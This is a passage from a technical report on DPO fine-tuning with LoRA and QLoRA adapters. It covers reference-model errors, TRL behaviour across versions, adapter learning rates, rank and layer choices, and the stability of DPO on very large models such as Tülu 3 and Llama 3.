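| Any change, with the correct reference model | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |

The first row shows the likely pattern when SFT used the preferred answers, as in the original dialogue experiment. Part of the margin is then already present before DPO training begins. To reach a margin of 2, the policy in the first row needs an $h$ of only 5, compared with 20 under the correct reference model.

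Adam largely cancels a reduction that affects every pair equally, but it does not cancel differences between pairs. The pair in the third row has about 4.5 times the weight of the pair in the first, although both should start with the same weight. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that SFT moved in the wrong direction. Some of those may be hard pairs that deserve the extra weight, and others may be mislabeled.

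The error can also hide likelihood displacement. In the first row, the preferred answer starts with an implicit reward of 2.0. Its log-probability can fall by 20 before the logged reward turns negative, and by then the answer is about 490 million times less likely than under the SFT model. The second row has the same problem, even though its margin and gradient are correct.

A run with this error is still valid DPO, but with the base model as the reference. The optimal policy in the derivation then reweights the base model's answers, and nothing in the objective keeps the policy close to the SFT model. The policy could therefore lose some of the behaviour it learned in SFT, but the error gives no particular reason to expect a sudden collapse.

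The evidence that the error does harm consists of warnings and case reports. Shamima's *Exploring DPO's Implicit Reward*, a page accompanying a set of 0.5-billion-parameter models, warns that the wrong reference model "silently changes every implicit-reward number". The project scores new answers by their implicit rewards, so the wrong reference model would distort the results even if training had gone well. Shamima avoided the error from the start and reports no run with the wrong reference model for comparison.

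In another user's experiments, *TRL/Original DPO*, the original DPO code clearly outperformed Hugging Face's TRL library. But the original code ran in 32 bits with two full models, while the TRL runs used LoRA in BF16. Number precision alone can change the best learning rate by a factor of 32, so the result is weak evidence about the reference model. None of these reports includes a controlled test, which would start two runs from the same SFT adapter, with the same data and seed, and switch that adapter off for the reference model in only one of them.

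### Ways to keep the SFT model as the reference

A developer can merge the SFT adapter into the base model and train a new adapter on top. Switching off the new adapter then gives the SFT model. The developer can also load the SFT adapter twice, train one copy and freeze the other, and switch between them. Other options are to load the SFT model separately or to compute its log-probabilities before training. The table gives the extra memory each method needs for the 7-billion-parameter example.

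| Method | Extra memory during DPO | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Merge the SFT adapter first | none | rounding errors if the base model is in 4 bits |
| Keep a frozen copy of the SFT adapter | about 80 megabytes | the software must support two adapters |
| Load a separate reference model | 14 gigabytes in 16 bits | memory |
| Precompute log-probabilities | almost none | the pairs and the reference model must stay fixed |

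Keeping a frozen copy of the adapter is usually the best choice for QLoRA, since it adds little memory and doesn't change the 4-bit weights. AgileRL, another training library, uses a separate reference adapter by default, according to its guide *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*. When a user loads a checkpoint from an earlier stage, the library copies the trained adapter into the reference adapter, so the SFT model becomes the reference model for DPO.

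*Qwen2.5-3B Vietnamese SFT + DPO LoRA Adapter* (Hoàng) used a frozen copy as the reference for a 4-bit model of 3 billion parameters. Training on 2,000 pairs took 46 minutes on one Tesla T4, an older data-centre GPU. At the end, the average implicit reward was 0.11 for the preferred answers and 0.04 for the rejected ones. With beta at 0.1, the preferred answers' log-probabilities had therefore risen by about 1.1 on average. GPT-4o-mini preferred the DPO model's answer on four of eight prompts and the SFT model's on one, with three ties. The run shows that the method works on modest hardware, but eight prompts are too few to measure any effect on quality.

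A separate reference model is the simplest option where memory allows. Hugging Face's *Training customization* gives an example that loads the reference model in 8 bits, which would cut the 14 gigabytes to 7. The rounding makes it differ slightly from a 16-bit policy, so the starting margins will be close to zero but not exactly zero.

Precomputing the reference log-probabilities means storing only two numbers per pair, or about half a megabyte for the 60,000 pairs of UltraFeedback. It also saves time if training makes several passes over the data, since the reference model scores each answer only once. However, it does not ensure that the right model serves as the reference. If the SFT adapter is off during precomputing, the software stores the base model's log-probabilities and uses them throughout training.

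The choice of method also determines how to load the finished model. After merging, the DPO adapter contains only the DPO changes and belongs on the merged model. With a frozen copy, the trained adapter contains both the SFT and DPO changes and belongs on the original base model. Hoàng warns against also loading the SFT adapter underneath it, which would apply the SFT changes twice.

### Merging an adapter into a 4-bit model

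QLoRA trains the adapter on top of base weights rounded to 4 bits, so the adapter can learn to compensate for some of the rounding errors. If a developer later merges the adapter into the original 16-bit weights, it still corrects for errors that those weights don't have. In the documentation for TRL 0.7.10, Hugging Face said this leads to "1-2% reduced performance" and more empty responses, but cited no experiment.

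It is better to convert the rounded 4-bit weights back to 16 bits and then add the adapter. The merged weights then nearly match those the SFT model used during training. Hugging Face's later documentation credits this advice to Marie. The older version credits Tim Dettmers, one of QLoRA's creators, with advice to quantise the base model, merge the adapter and convert the result to BF16. Both procedures add the adapter to the rounded weights.

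The merged model is in 16 bits and takes four times as much memory as the 4-bit base. Converting it back to 4 bits saves that memory but can erase much of what SFT changed. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Suppose these are 0.01 apart, and a base weight is 0.025. If the adapter adds 0.002, the sum of 0.027 rounds back to 0.025 and the change disappears. If it adds 0.006, the sum of 0.031 rounds to 0.035, so the weight changes by 0.01 instead of 0.006. QLoRA's real values are unevenly spaced and scaled separately for each block of weights, but rounding affects them in the same way. Small updates to BF16 weights can vanish in a similar way, though 4-bit values are much further apart.

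Software may also do part of the conversion automatically. In the forum thread *Do I need to dequantization before merging the qlora*, a user converted the weights to 16 bits and then called the merge function of PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library. The merge failed because the function tried to convert the same weights again. A developer should therefore check whether the merge function converts the weights itself, and whether its output is in 4 or 16 bits.

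### What TRL uses as the reference model

TRL's behaviour depends on the version. In 0.7.10, if the user supplied no reference model, the trainer used the model with its adapter switched off as the reference. This was correct for a new adapter on a merged SFT model, but if the user continued training an SFT adapter, the reference became the base model without SFT. To avoid this, users could load the SFT adapter a second time and set `ref_adapter_name` to the name of that copy. Shamima's warning concerns version 0.15.2, so the same risk existed there.

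The release notes for 0.7.11, *DPO important fixes*, list a new error message for users who supply both a separate reference model and the settings for a new adapter. The error prevents this confusing combination, but it does not detect a reference model that has not been through SFT.

TRL 0.29 removed the `ref_adapter_name` setting, according to an automatically generated summary of *bump trl to 0.29* (hjh0119, 2026), a code change to another training library built on TRL. That library added the setting back for its own users, but older tutorials that rely on the setting may not work with a current version of TRL.

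Hugging Face's documentation for a later development version, dating from when 1.10 was the latest stable release, defines the default reference model as "the model state before DPO training starts". Users can still load an SFT adapter and continue training it. Under this definition, the reference model should be the SFT model, which would fix the old problem. However, the documentation does not explain how the trainer preserves that state, and Hugging Face's adapter guide describes the frozen base model as the automatic reference model, which is correct only for a new adapter. Anyone continuing an SFT adapter should therefore check the first training step, whatever the version.

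TRL can also update the reference model during training, by default mixing in 60% of the current policy every 512 steps. This option is not supported when an adapter is trained without a separate reference model. It also cannot be used with precomputed reference log-probabilities, because they would be out of date after the first update.

### Checking the first step

If the policy and the reference model are identical, the ordinary DPO loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, before the first update. In the worked example, the wrong reference model would give 0.201, so checking the first loss would reveal the error.

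By default, TRL logs the average loss over every ten steps and does not log the first step separately, so the first logged value includes the effect of several updates. Users can turn on `logging_first_step`, or run an evaluation before training with `eval_on_start`. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, could also make the two models' log-probabilities differ, but TRL turns it off by default.

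The average loss can look right by coincidence. If two thirds of the pairs started at a margin of 1.5 and one third at −1.5, the average loss would be 0.70. The logged implicit rewards are a better test, because the averages for the preferred and rejected answers should both be zero at the start. This test also works when an added SFT term or a different loss changes the expected starting value. For example, the IPO loss in the form given earlier starts at 25 when beta is 0.1. TRL's accuracy figure is less useful here. It counts only pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher reward, so an accuracy of zero is normal when all rewards are exactly zero.

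A correct starting loss shows only that the two models agree. The loss would also be 0.693 if a developer forgot to load the SFT adapter and trained a new one on the base model, or if merging and rounding had damaged the SFT model. Comparing the starting policy's loss on held-out SFT examples with the loss at the end of SFT can catch these mistakes.

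## Learning rate, rank and placement of LoRA adapters

There is little evidence that DPO is less stable on LoRA adapters than with full fine-tuning. In a comparison on a 0.5-billion-parameter model, both methods gave nearly the same results once the adapter's learning rate was ten times higher. The test was small, and the same researchers used only adapters on their larger models. LoRA also adds two settings, the adapter's rank and the layers it covers, and both can change how far training moves the policy.

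### Why an adapter needs a higher learning rate

An adapted weight matrix is $W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$, and $B$ starts at zero. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $W'$. The chain rule gives the gradients of the two small matrices:

$$\nabla_B\mathcal{L}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,G A^{\top},\qquad \nabla_A\mathcal{L}=\frac{\alpha}{r}\,B^{\top}G$$

While $B$ is zero, the gradient of $A$ is zero too, so the first update changes only $B$. LoRA multiplies that update by $A$, whose random starting values are small, before adding it to the model's weights.

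Suppose the entries of $A$ have a typical size of 0.01 and $\alpha/r$ is 2. On the first step, Adam moves each entry of $B$ by about the learning rate $\eta$. At rank 1, this changes a weight in $W'$ by $2\times\eta\times0.01=0.02\eta$, whereas full fine-tuning would change it by $\eta$. At rank 32, the change is a sum of 32 such terms with differing signs, so it is typically about $\sqrt{32}\times0.02\eta\approx0.11\eta$, or a ninth of the step in full fine-tuning.

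A higher learning rate makes up the difference. This arithmetic can't give the exact factor, because the starting values of $A$ depend on the layer's width and the software. An adapter can also change the matrix along only $r$ directions, so a change of the same size usually lowers the loss less than it would in full fine-tuning.

The matrix $A$ receives a gradient from the second step on, but it changes slowly at the low learning rates DPO needs. At a learning rate of 5e-6, even 1,000 Adam steps in the same direction would move an entry by only about 0.005. In a short DPO run, most of the learning probably happens in $B$.

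Adam cancels the factor $\alpha/r$ in the gradients, but the factor still multiplies the product $BA$, so doubling $\alpha$ doubles the first change in $W'$, just as doubling the learning rate would. At rank 32, the two conventions in Hugging Face's adapter guide give an $\alpha$ of 64 or 16. With the same learning rate, the first change in $W'$ would be four times as large at 64 as at 16.

If $\alpha$ stays fixed, the first step is about as strong at rank 128 as at rank 8. Each of the $r$ columns of $B$ helps to lower the loss, and each contribution is scaled by $\alpha/r$, so their combined effect is roughly proportional to $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is always twice the rank, the first step is 16 times stronger at rank 128 than at rank 8, and the learning rate needs retuning. In *LoRTA*, Hounie, Kanatsoulis and colleagues (2024) describe the division by $r$ as a way to reduce such retuning,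 and cite work showing that it can be a poor choice at high ranks.

### Full fine-tuning and LoRA on the same model

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) compared LoRA adapters directly with full fine-tuning in *BA-DPO*, which develops a version of DPO that corrects for annotators' biases. They planned to use adapters on larger models and wanted to know whether the two methods would behave alike.

In one experiment, answers from UltraFeedback were signed with first names that signal a gender and a race, and 60 simulated annotators favoured, on average, women's names and Black-coded names. The reference model gave each group of names a probability of about one half, so the shift from one half after DPO measures how thoroughly the policy learned the annotators' preference.

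The researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct as the policy for 1,000 steps, with 32 preference pairs per step and a $\beta$ of 0.1. The adapters had rank 32 and an $\alpha$ of 64, and covered all linear layers. Both methods kept their trainable weights in 32 bits, which avoids losing small updates to rounding. A reward model judged the answers after the researchers removed the signatures.

| Training | Learning rate | Probability of a woman's name | Probability of a Black-coded name | Judge's score | KL per token |
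|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0.498 | 0.517 | −3.30 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 5e-7 | 0.964 | 0.992 | −2.75 | 0.037 |
| LoRA | 5e-6 | 0.952 | 0.988 | −2.71 | 0.038 |
| LoRA | 2e-5 | 0.996 | 0.998 | −2.46 | 0.032 |

At a learning rate of 5e-6, the adapter matched full fine-tuning on every measure. At 2e-5, it learned the gender bias more thoroughly, with odds of about 250 to 1 for a woman's name, compared with 27 to 1 after full fine-tuning. Ferrara and colleagues consider this rate too high because their corrected version of DPO removed only 72% of the gender shift, compared with 93% at the lower rate. They think the policy had learned part of the bias before the correction could absorb it.

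The run at 2e-5 was acceptable for ordinary DPO. It had a slightly lower KL divergence and a slightly higher judge's score than full fine-tuning, though the difference in score is about as large as the variation between seeds. The policy also had not overshot DPO's own target. In pairs that differed only in the gender of the name, the woman's name won about 72% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.95. With beta at 0.1, DPO's optimal policy would shift the log-odds by $0.95/0.1=9.5$, giving odds of about 13,000 to 1.

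The match at 5e-6 is good evidence that a rank-32 adapter can learn what full fine-tuning learns in this task. It is weaker evidence about stability, because the comparison used one seed, one learning rate for full fine-tuning and two for LoRA, and none of these runs collapsed. Comparing stability would require raising the learning rates for both methods until the runs failed, with several seeds at each rate. It would also require tracking the preferred answers' log-probabilities, since likelihood displacement is hard to detect from names and KL divergence.

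The factor of ten also appears in their SFT settings, which were 1e-5 for full fine-tuning and 1e-4 for adapters on larger models. For both full fine-tuning and adapters, the DPO rate was one-twentieth of the SFT rate. A developer who trains an adapter with SFT and keeps the same rate for DPO could therefore be using 20 times the rate that worked here, and might mistake the resulting failure for a weakness of adapters.

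### Learning rates at 7 billion parameters and above

Ferrara and colleagues trained adapters on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B at a learning rate of 5e-6, with three seeds each. After DPO, the probability of a woman's name was 0.967 on Llama and 0.988 on Mistral, with 95% intervals of about ±0.01. This close agreement is evidence against strong sensitivity to the seed at this rate. They did not fully fine-tune these models, so the evidence for the factor of ten comes only from their 0.5-billion-parameter model. The collapse they report occurred when they fully fine-tuned that model with a length penalty at its published strength, and the answers shrank to 138 tokens.

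Other researchers have used higher rates. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Chen, Dong and Zhang, 2025) trained adapters at 1e-5. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) used 5e-5, as did Hounie and colleagues. The last column of the table shows the rate multiplied by $\alpha$, a rough measure of how strong the first step is in each matrix.

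| Study | Models | Rank | $\alpha$ | Learning rate | $\alpha$ × rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrara and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B | 32 | 64 | 5e-6 | 3.2e-4 |
| Chen, Dong and Zhang | Qwen2.5 (3B to 14B), Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 32 | 1e-5 | 3.2e-4 |
| Hounie and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 1 and higher | 16 | 5e-5 | 8e-4 |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Mistral-7B, LLaMA-1-7B and tuned versions | 16 | 32 | 5e-5 | 1.6e-3 |

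The first two studies have the same product, although their settings differ. The DPO guide for Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, recommends a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate between 1e-6 and 1e-5, lower than for SFT. The first two studies fall within that range, and the other two are well above it. The guide gives no rank or $\alpha$, so its range is only a starting point.

Some runs at the highest product failed badly. Thakkar and colleagues ran over 300 experiments with LoRA and QLoRA. Each DPO run lasted 700 steps, with 16 preference pairs per step. The table gives scores on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, after DPO with QLoRA on Anthropic's dialogues.

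| Model | Instruction-tuned beforehand | Trained on harmlessness pairs | Trained on helpfulness pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | no | 14.9% | 39.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | yes | 37.8% | 38.0% |
| LLaMA-1-7B | no | 22.3% | 28.0% |
| Vicuna (based on LLaMA-1) | yes | 33.1% | 33.5% |

Training on harmlessness pairs lowered Mistral-7B's score by almost 25 points, from 39.5%. The instruction-tuned version lost less than one point from 38.5% with the same pairs, rank and learning rate. Mistral-7B also avoided the drop when trained on a different dataset, scoring 40.2% with the harmlessness pairs of BeaverTails, whose safe answers are more informative than simple refusals.

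This pattern points to the starting model and the data rather than the adapter. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a model without instruction tuning makes a poor implicit reward model, and recommend SFT before DPO. Tinker's guide also recommends starting from a model that already writes answers like those in the preference pairs. The high learning rate may have made the failures worse, but it can't fully explain them, since the instruction-tuned models withstood it. The study did not include full fine-tuning, so it can't show whether that would have worked better.

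LoRA and QLoRA gave similar results overall, but not always. DPO on BeaverTails' harmlessness pairs lowered Mistral-7B's score on a toxicity test (higher is better) from 1.26 to 0.64 with LoRA and to −3.70 with QLoRA. DPO on the helpfulness pairs lowered it to about −9.4 with both.

### How much rank DPO needs

Thakkar and colleagues tried ranks of 8, 16 and 32 for DPO and chose 16 based on validation performance. They did not publish results for each rank, so their 300 experiments show little about the effect of rank.

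Hounie and colleagues tested much smaller adapters, called LoRTA. Ordinary LoRA gives each adapted matrix its own $A$ and $B$. LoRTA combines the changes to all these matrices into one five-dimensional array, so that layers, attention heads and types of matrix share most of their parameters. On Llama-2-7B, a rank-1 LoRA adapter had 524,000 trainable parameters and a rank-1 LoRTA adapter about 4,000. After one pass of DPO over a preference dataset, the held-out loss was 0.44 for LoRA and 0.43 for LoRTA. MT-Bench scores were also close, at 4.08 and 4.14.

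With DPO, raising LoRTA's rank did not steadily improve the loss, and rank 2 did worse than ordinary LoRA. In the same researchers' SFT experiment, the loss fell steadily as the number of parameters grew. Rank means something different in LoRTA's shared array than in LoRA, and the researchers had not tuned the settings for each rank, so the DPO result is not a reason for caution about LoRA ranks. The more useful finding is that a few thousand parameters were enough to bring the DPO loss well below its starting value of 0.693.

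An argument from *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) may help explain this. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Schulman and the lab found LoRA matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at rank 1. They reasoned that such training needs very little capacity because it conveys little information.

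Part of this argument also applies to DPO. A label that picks one of two answers holds at most one bit, so the 60,000 labels of UltraFeedback hold at most 60,000 bits, far less than half a million parameters can store. But the DPO gradient also depends on the wording of both answers, so a policy can learn much more than one bit from a pair, including wording it is better not to memorise. Low ranks are plausibly enough for DPO, but this argument does not guarantee it.

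### Indirect evidence from reinforcement learning

Two studies from 2026 varied rank more systematically, but they used GRPO instead of DPO. GRPO samples several answers to each prompt from the policy and trains the policy on their relative scores. A bad update therefore worsens the answers used in the next round of training, which cannot happen in DPO on a fixed dataset.

Rottman and colleagues asked whether a low rank keeps the policy close to the reference model. For a single layer with $d$ outputs and $k$ inputs, they derive an upper bound that holds with high probability, up to terms of second order in the learning rate:

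$$\mathrm{KL}\;\lesssim\;S\,e^{S},\qquad S=C\,\big(2\sqrt{r}+\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{k}\big)^2$$

Here $C$ grows with the learning rate, the number of steps and the limit on the size of the gradient. A higher rank raises the bound only modestly. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, going from rank 4 to rank 128 increases $S$ by 30%. A higher bound doesn't prove that the KL divergence is higher. The derivation leaves out the factor $\alpha/r$ and assumes that $B$ starts with random values. If $B$ starts at zero, only one of the two terms that make the bound depend on rank remains. The researchers present the theorem as intuition and do not expect it to predict results for real models.

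The effect was larger in their experiments, which trained three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on school mathematics for 300 steps, with ranks from 4 to 128. The KL divergence was about ten times higher at ranks of 64 and above than at 16 and below. Accuracy hardly changed. Without a KL penalty, Qwen2.5-3B scored between 75.6% and 77.6% on GSM8K at every rank. In these short runs with one seed, a larger distance from the reference model did no visible harm.

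Rottman and colleagues also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on Gemma-3-1B. Without a KL penalty, the reward fell to zero in full fine-tuning but stayed high with the adapter, which suggests that adapters can be more stable. But they list only one learning rate, 5e-6. If they also used it for full fine-tuning, it may have been too high, since full fine-tuning needed a tenth of the adapter's rate in the DPO comparison.

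That DPO comparison is also evidence against the idea that a low rank restrains the policy. At matched learning rates, the KL divergence was 0.038 per token with a rank-32 adapter and 0.037 with full fine-tuning, so the adapter showed no restraining effect once it had learned the preference as well as full fine-tuning had. A much lower rank might still restrain the policy.

In the other reinforcement-learning study, *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on hard mathematics problems without prior SFT, and high ranks failed badly.

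| Rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 79.3% |
| 4 | 79.3% |
| 8 | 78.1% |
| 16 | 76.2% |
| 32 | 77.3% |
| 64 | 73.1% |
| 128 | 4.7% |
| 256 | 2.3% |

The researchers kept $\alpha$ at 32 for every rank, so the high-rank runs should not have started with much stronger steps, and the problem must have developed later. They found that most of the weight change in the collapsed adapters was concentrated in a few of the available directions, but this does not establish why the adapters failed.

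The rank limit also depended on the other settings. Training at rank 64 worked with a batch size of 64, but collapsed with both seeds at batch sizes of 128 and 256. Larger batches meant fewer updates, because each run made one pass over the data. Kazakov and Javat do not claim a universal limit on rank. They note that Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at high ranks, and attribute the difference to the combination of batch size, length of training and learning-rate schedule.

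Rottman and colleagues' models also kept their accuracy at rank 128, although they were smaller, already instruction-tuned and trained for fewer steps. The reinforcement-learning results are weak evidence that rank 128 is unsafe for DPO, but they are a reason to test a high rank before relying on it. Low ranks did at least as well in both studies, so there is little reason to start with a high one.

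### Which layers to adapt

With a fixed number of trainable parameters, a developer can give high-rank adapters to a few layers or lower-rank adapters to all of them. Chen, Dong and Zhang compared these options using 10,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues, with beta at 0.1 and three seeds for the loss measurements. They adapted only the attention matrices, which control how each token draws on earlier ones. The table shows the three main set-ups for Qwen2.5-7B.

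| Set-up | Adapted layers | Rank | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 9 middle layers | 16 | 3.2 million |
| Spread | all 28 layers | 5 or 6 | 3.2 million |
| Large | all 28 layers | 16 | about 10 million |

The middle set-up had a lower held-out loss than the spread one by 0.0086 on Qwen and 0.0057 on Llama-3.1-8B, and both 95% intervals exclude zero. The researchers also moved a nine-layer block through the Qwen model. The average loss was 0.6919 with the block at the bottom and 0.6753 at the best position, which was slightly above the middle. Llama's best position was slightly below the middle.

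All of these losses are close to the starting value of 0.693. A pair with a loss of 0.6753 has a margin of only about 0.04, so the policies had moved very little. The 0.0086 difference on Qwen is small in absolute terms, but it is about half the best improvement from any block. The middle layers may just learn faster in runs this short, and the gap could shrink with more training.

A lower loss did not reliably produce better answers. On Qwen2.5-7B, one language-model judge, DeepSeek-v4-pro, preferred the middle set-up to the spread one by a net 8.1 percentage points. A second judge, GPT-5.5, also favoured the middle set-up, but its interval included zero. On Llama, both judges preferred the spread set-up, DeepSeek by 7.6 points, although the spread set-up had the higher loss. On Qwen2.5-14B, the middle set-up scored 0.09 higher than the spread one on a five-point scale. The answers came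 from one training seed per set-up, so the intervals do not account for variation between training runs.

The large set-up had three times as many parameters, and at the same learning rate and $\alpha$ its first step should have been about three times as strong in total. But its held-out loss did not differ clearly from that of a block near the middle (the middle set-up on Qwen, layers 9 to 19 on Llama). Both language-model judges preferred the large set-up to that block on Llama, by 6.1 and 7.7 points, and found no clear difference on Qwen. Human votes favoured the large set-up on both models, but the intervals included zero. The human judges were the three researchers, who read Chinese translations of the answers.

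Switching off parts of a trained adapter may help explain why loss and quality disagree. In the large Llama set-up, keeping only the middle third of the adapters preserved 64.5% of the improvement in loss, but removing the lowest third cut the quality score by 0.46 on the five-point scale. The lower layers can evidently affect the policy's answers more than the loss on existing pairs indicates, so a developer who chooses layers by held-out loss alone could leave out adapters that matter for quality.

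The middle set-up has a clearer advantage in memory and speed. Its peak memory use was about 18 gigabytes lower than the spread set-up's, and each step took about 19% less time, although both had the same number of trainable parameters. This is probably because gradients need to flow back only to the lowest adapted layer, so the software can skip computing them for the layers below it.

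## DPO on very large and mixture-of-experts models

The best controlled evidence does not support the idea that DPO becomes less stable as models grow. In a comparison of three sizes, the smallest model overoptimised most. But the largest had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the developers of models with 70 to 405 billion parameters published recipes rather than experiments across sizes. Mixture-of-experts models have an additional problem that comes from how they distribute tokens among experts and can appear at moderate sizes.

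### Overoptimisation at three sizes

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries. After SFT, they ran DPO, IPO and SLiC, a loss that stops widening the margin once it reaches 1. They tried seven values of beta and kept the learning rate at 5e-7 and the batch size at 128 for every model. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones.

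Because beta varied, the runs ended at different distances from the reference model, which let the researchers plot win rate against KL divergence. Under all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At the same beta, the 1-billion-parameter model moved further from its reference model, reached lower win rates and started to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimisation, and with IPO it showed little or none. But with a weak constraint, most of its runs peaked after about a quarter of the data and then declined, so even one pass through the data could be too long.

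The results fit a curve that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality is

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to its starting level at 2.7 times that value, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. In RLHF, the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model. A DPO policy supplies its own implicit reward, so a larger policy also means a larger reward model, which may be one reason the larger models held up better. The exact shape of the curve is less certain, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

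Small models also relied more on answer length, which explained far more of the variation in log-ratios for the smallest model than for the other two. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity learns simple features of the data first. Models of every size relied more on length when the constraint was tight.

### The best settings at different sizes

A single learning rate may suit some model sizes better than others. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and beta on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They tested the same nine combinations on every model and added others where a model seemed to need them. The best learning rate for chat quality rose between 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, then fell steadily up to 14 billion.

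If Pythia models follow the same trend, a fixed learning rate of 5e-7 was more aggressive for the 6.9-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8-billion one. Yet the larger model overoptimised less, so the fixed rate strengthens the evidence that size was not the problem. This reasoning is weaker for the smallest Pythia model, because its size falls in the range where the best rate was still rising with model size.

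On the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst combinations of settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons between them. The best was 176 points above the SFT model, so the worst was about 119 points below it and would lose to it about two thirds of the time.

The trend in learning rates is also too rough to replace tuning. The ranking of the nine combinations could change sharply between neighbouring sizes, and settings did not transfer reliably to another preference dataset. Even at a single size, the best rate depended on the goal. The 4-billion-parameter model did best on chat tests at 4e-7 and on tests with fixed answers at 2e-6, a rate five times higher.

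Very small models were especially poor at predicting results for large ones. Two language-model judges ranked the nine combinations almost identically at 1.7 billion parameters and above, with correlations of at least 0.90, but at 0.6 billion the correlation was −0.27. The loss on held-out pairs also predicted downstream scores poorly. A better way to save compute is to try several settings on the target model and stop the runs early, since Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking was already informative after 20 to 30% of training.

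### Repeated rounds of DPO

Some developers run DPO in several rounds. After each round, the current policy writes new answers, a judge or reward model turns them into preference pairs, and the policy becomes the reference model for the next round. Fu and Xue (2026) write in *TPMM-DPO* that this process can become unstable "as model scale and the number of training iterations increase".

They provide no evidence for the part about scale. Their experiments used one model, Llama-3.2-3B, and the only work they cite for the resulting instability is the Pythia study, in which larger models overoptimised less.

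Their evidence on repeated rounds is more useful. They ran three rounds on 12,000 examples from Anthropic's dialogues and flipped a random share of the labels in each round. The table shows how often GPT-4.1-nano preferred the policy's answers to the SFT model's, with their own method in the last column.

| Labels flipped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with a merged reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
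| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With clean labels, ordinary DPO improved the model in every round. The third round made it worse only when some labels were wrong, which supports Fu and Xue's view that errors accumulate when a policy trained on bad labels becomes the next reference model.

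The method builds the reference model from a weighted average of the parameters of the policies so far. It learns the weighting from preference data, with an added term that discourages relying on a single policy. The merged reference model raised the third-round win rate by 6.9 points even with clean labels, so resistance to noise can't fully explain the gain. The average includes earlier policies, which may keep the reference model closer to the SFT model.

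### Tülu 3 at 70 and 405 billion parameters

Tülu 3 is the best documented case of one DPO recipe applied at several model sizes. Its developers first used UltraFeedback to compare losses on an early SFT model (*Tulu 3*, 2024). The table shows the DPO runs, all with 32 pairs per batch.

| Loss | Beta | Learning rate | Passes over the data | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | – | 55.7 |
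| DPO | 0.1 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 2 | 5e-7 | 3 | 46.8 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 3 | 53.4 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 10 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.2 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 15 | 5e-7 | 3 | 55.7 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 1e-7 | 3 | 56.1 |
| Length-normalised DPO | 5 | 5e-7 | 1 | 57.3 |

The developers chose length-normalised DPO because it was the only loss that beat the SFT model. But that run made one pass over the data, while the ordinary DPO run made three. At three passes and the same learning rate, length-normalised DPO with a beta of 5 scored lower than ordinary DPO. The runs are better evidence that too much training does harm than that length normalisation helps. Cutting three passes to one raised the score by 3.9 points, and cutting the learning rate to a fifth raised it by 2.7. The run with the loosest constraint, a beta of 2, scored almost 9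 points below the SFT model.

For the final models, the developers used a learning rate of 5e-7 at 8 billion parameters and 2e-7 at 70 billion. They lowered the rate because that is common practice in SFT on larger models, and they mention no failure that forced the change. They also tested several rates at 70 billion parameters on two mixes of preference data.

| Learning rate | Average score, earlier mix | Average score, final mix |
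|---|---|---|
| 5e-7 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| 2e-7 | 71.2 | 74.4 |
| 1.5e-7 | 71.1 | – |
| 1e-7 | 71.1 | – |

The higher learning rate scored 1.6 points better on one data mix and 3.2 points worse on the other, so the best rate depended on the data at a fixed model size. None of these scores suggests a collapse, even at the rate used for the 8-billion-parameter model.

The developers kept the learning rate at 2e-7 for the 405-billion-parameter model and doubled the batch size from 128 to 256. They had little compute for tuning at this size and followed earlier work in training larger models with a "lighter touch". The problems they report came from the hardware. Communication between the 256 GPUs running in parallel sometimes timed out, especially during reinforcement learning, and hardware failures forced fairly frequent restarts.

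### Llama 3 405B

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two changes Meta made to stabilise DPO when it trained its own chat model from the same 405-billion-parameter base. One was to exclude from the loss the formatting tokens that mark where a message begins and ends. When these tokens counted towards the loss, the model sometimes repeated the end of its answer or stopped abruptly.

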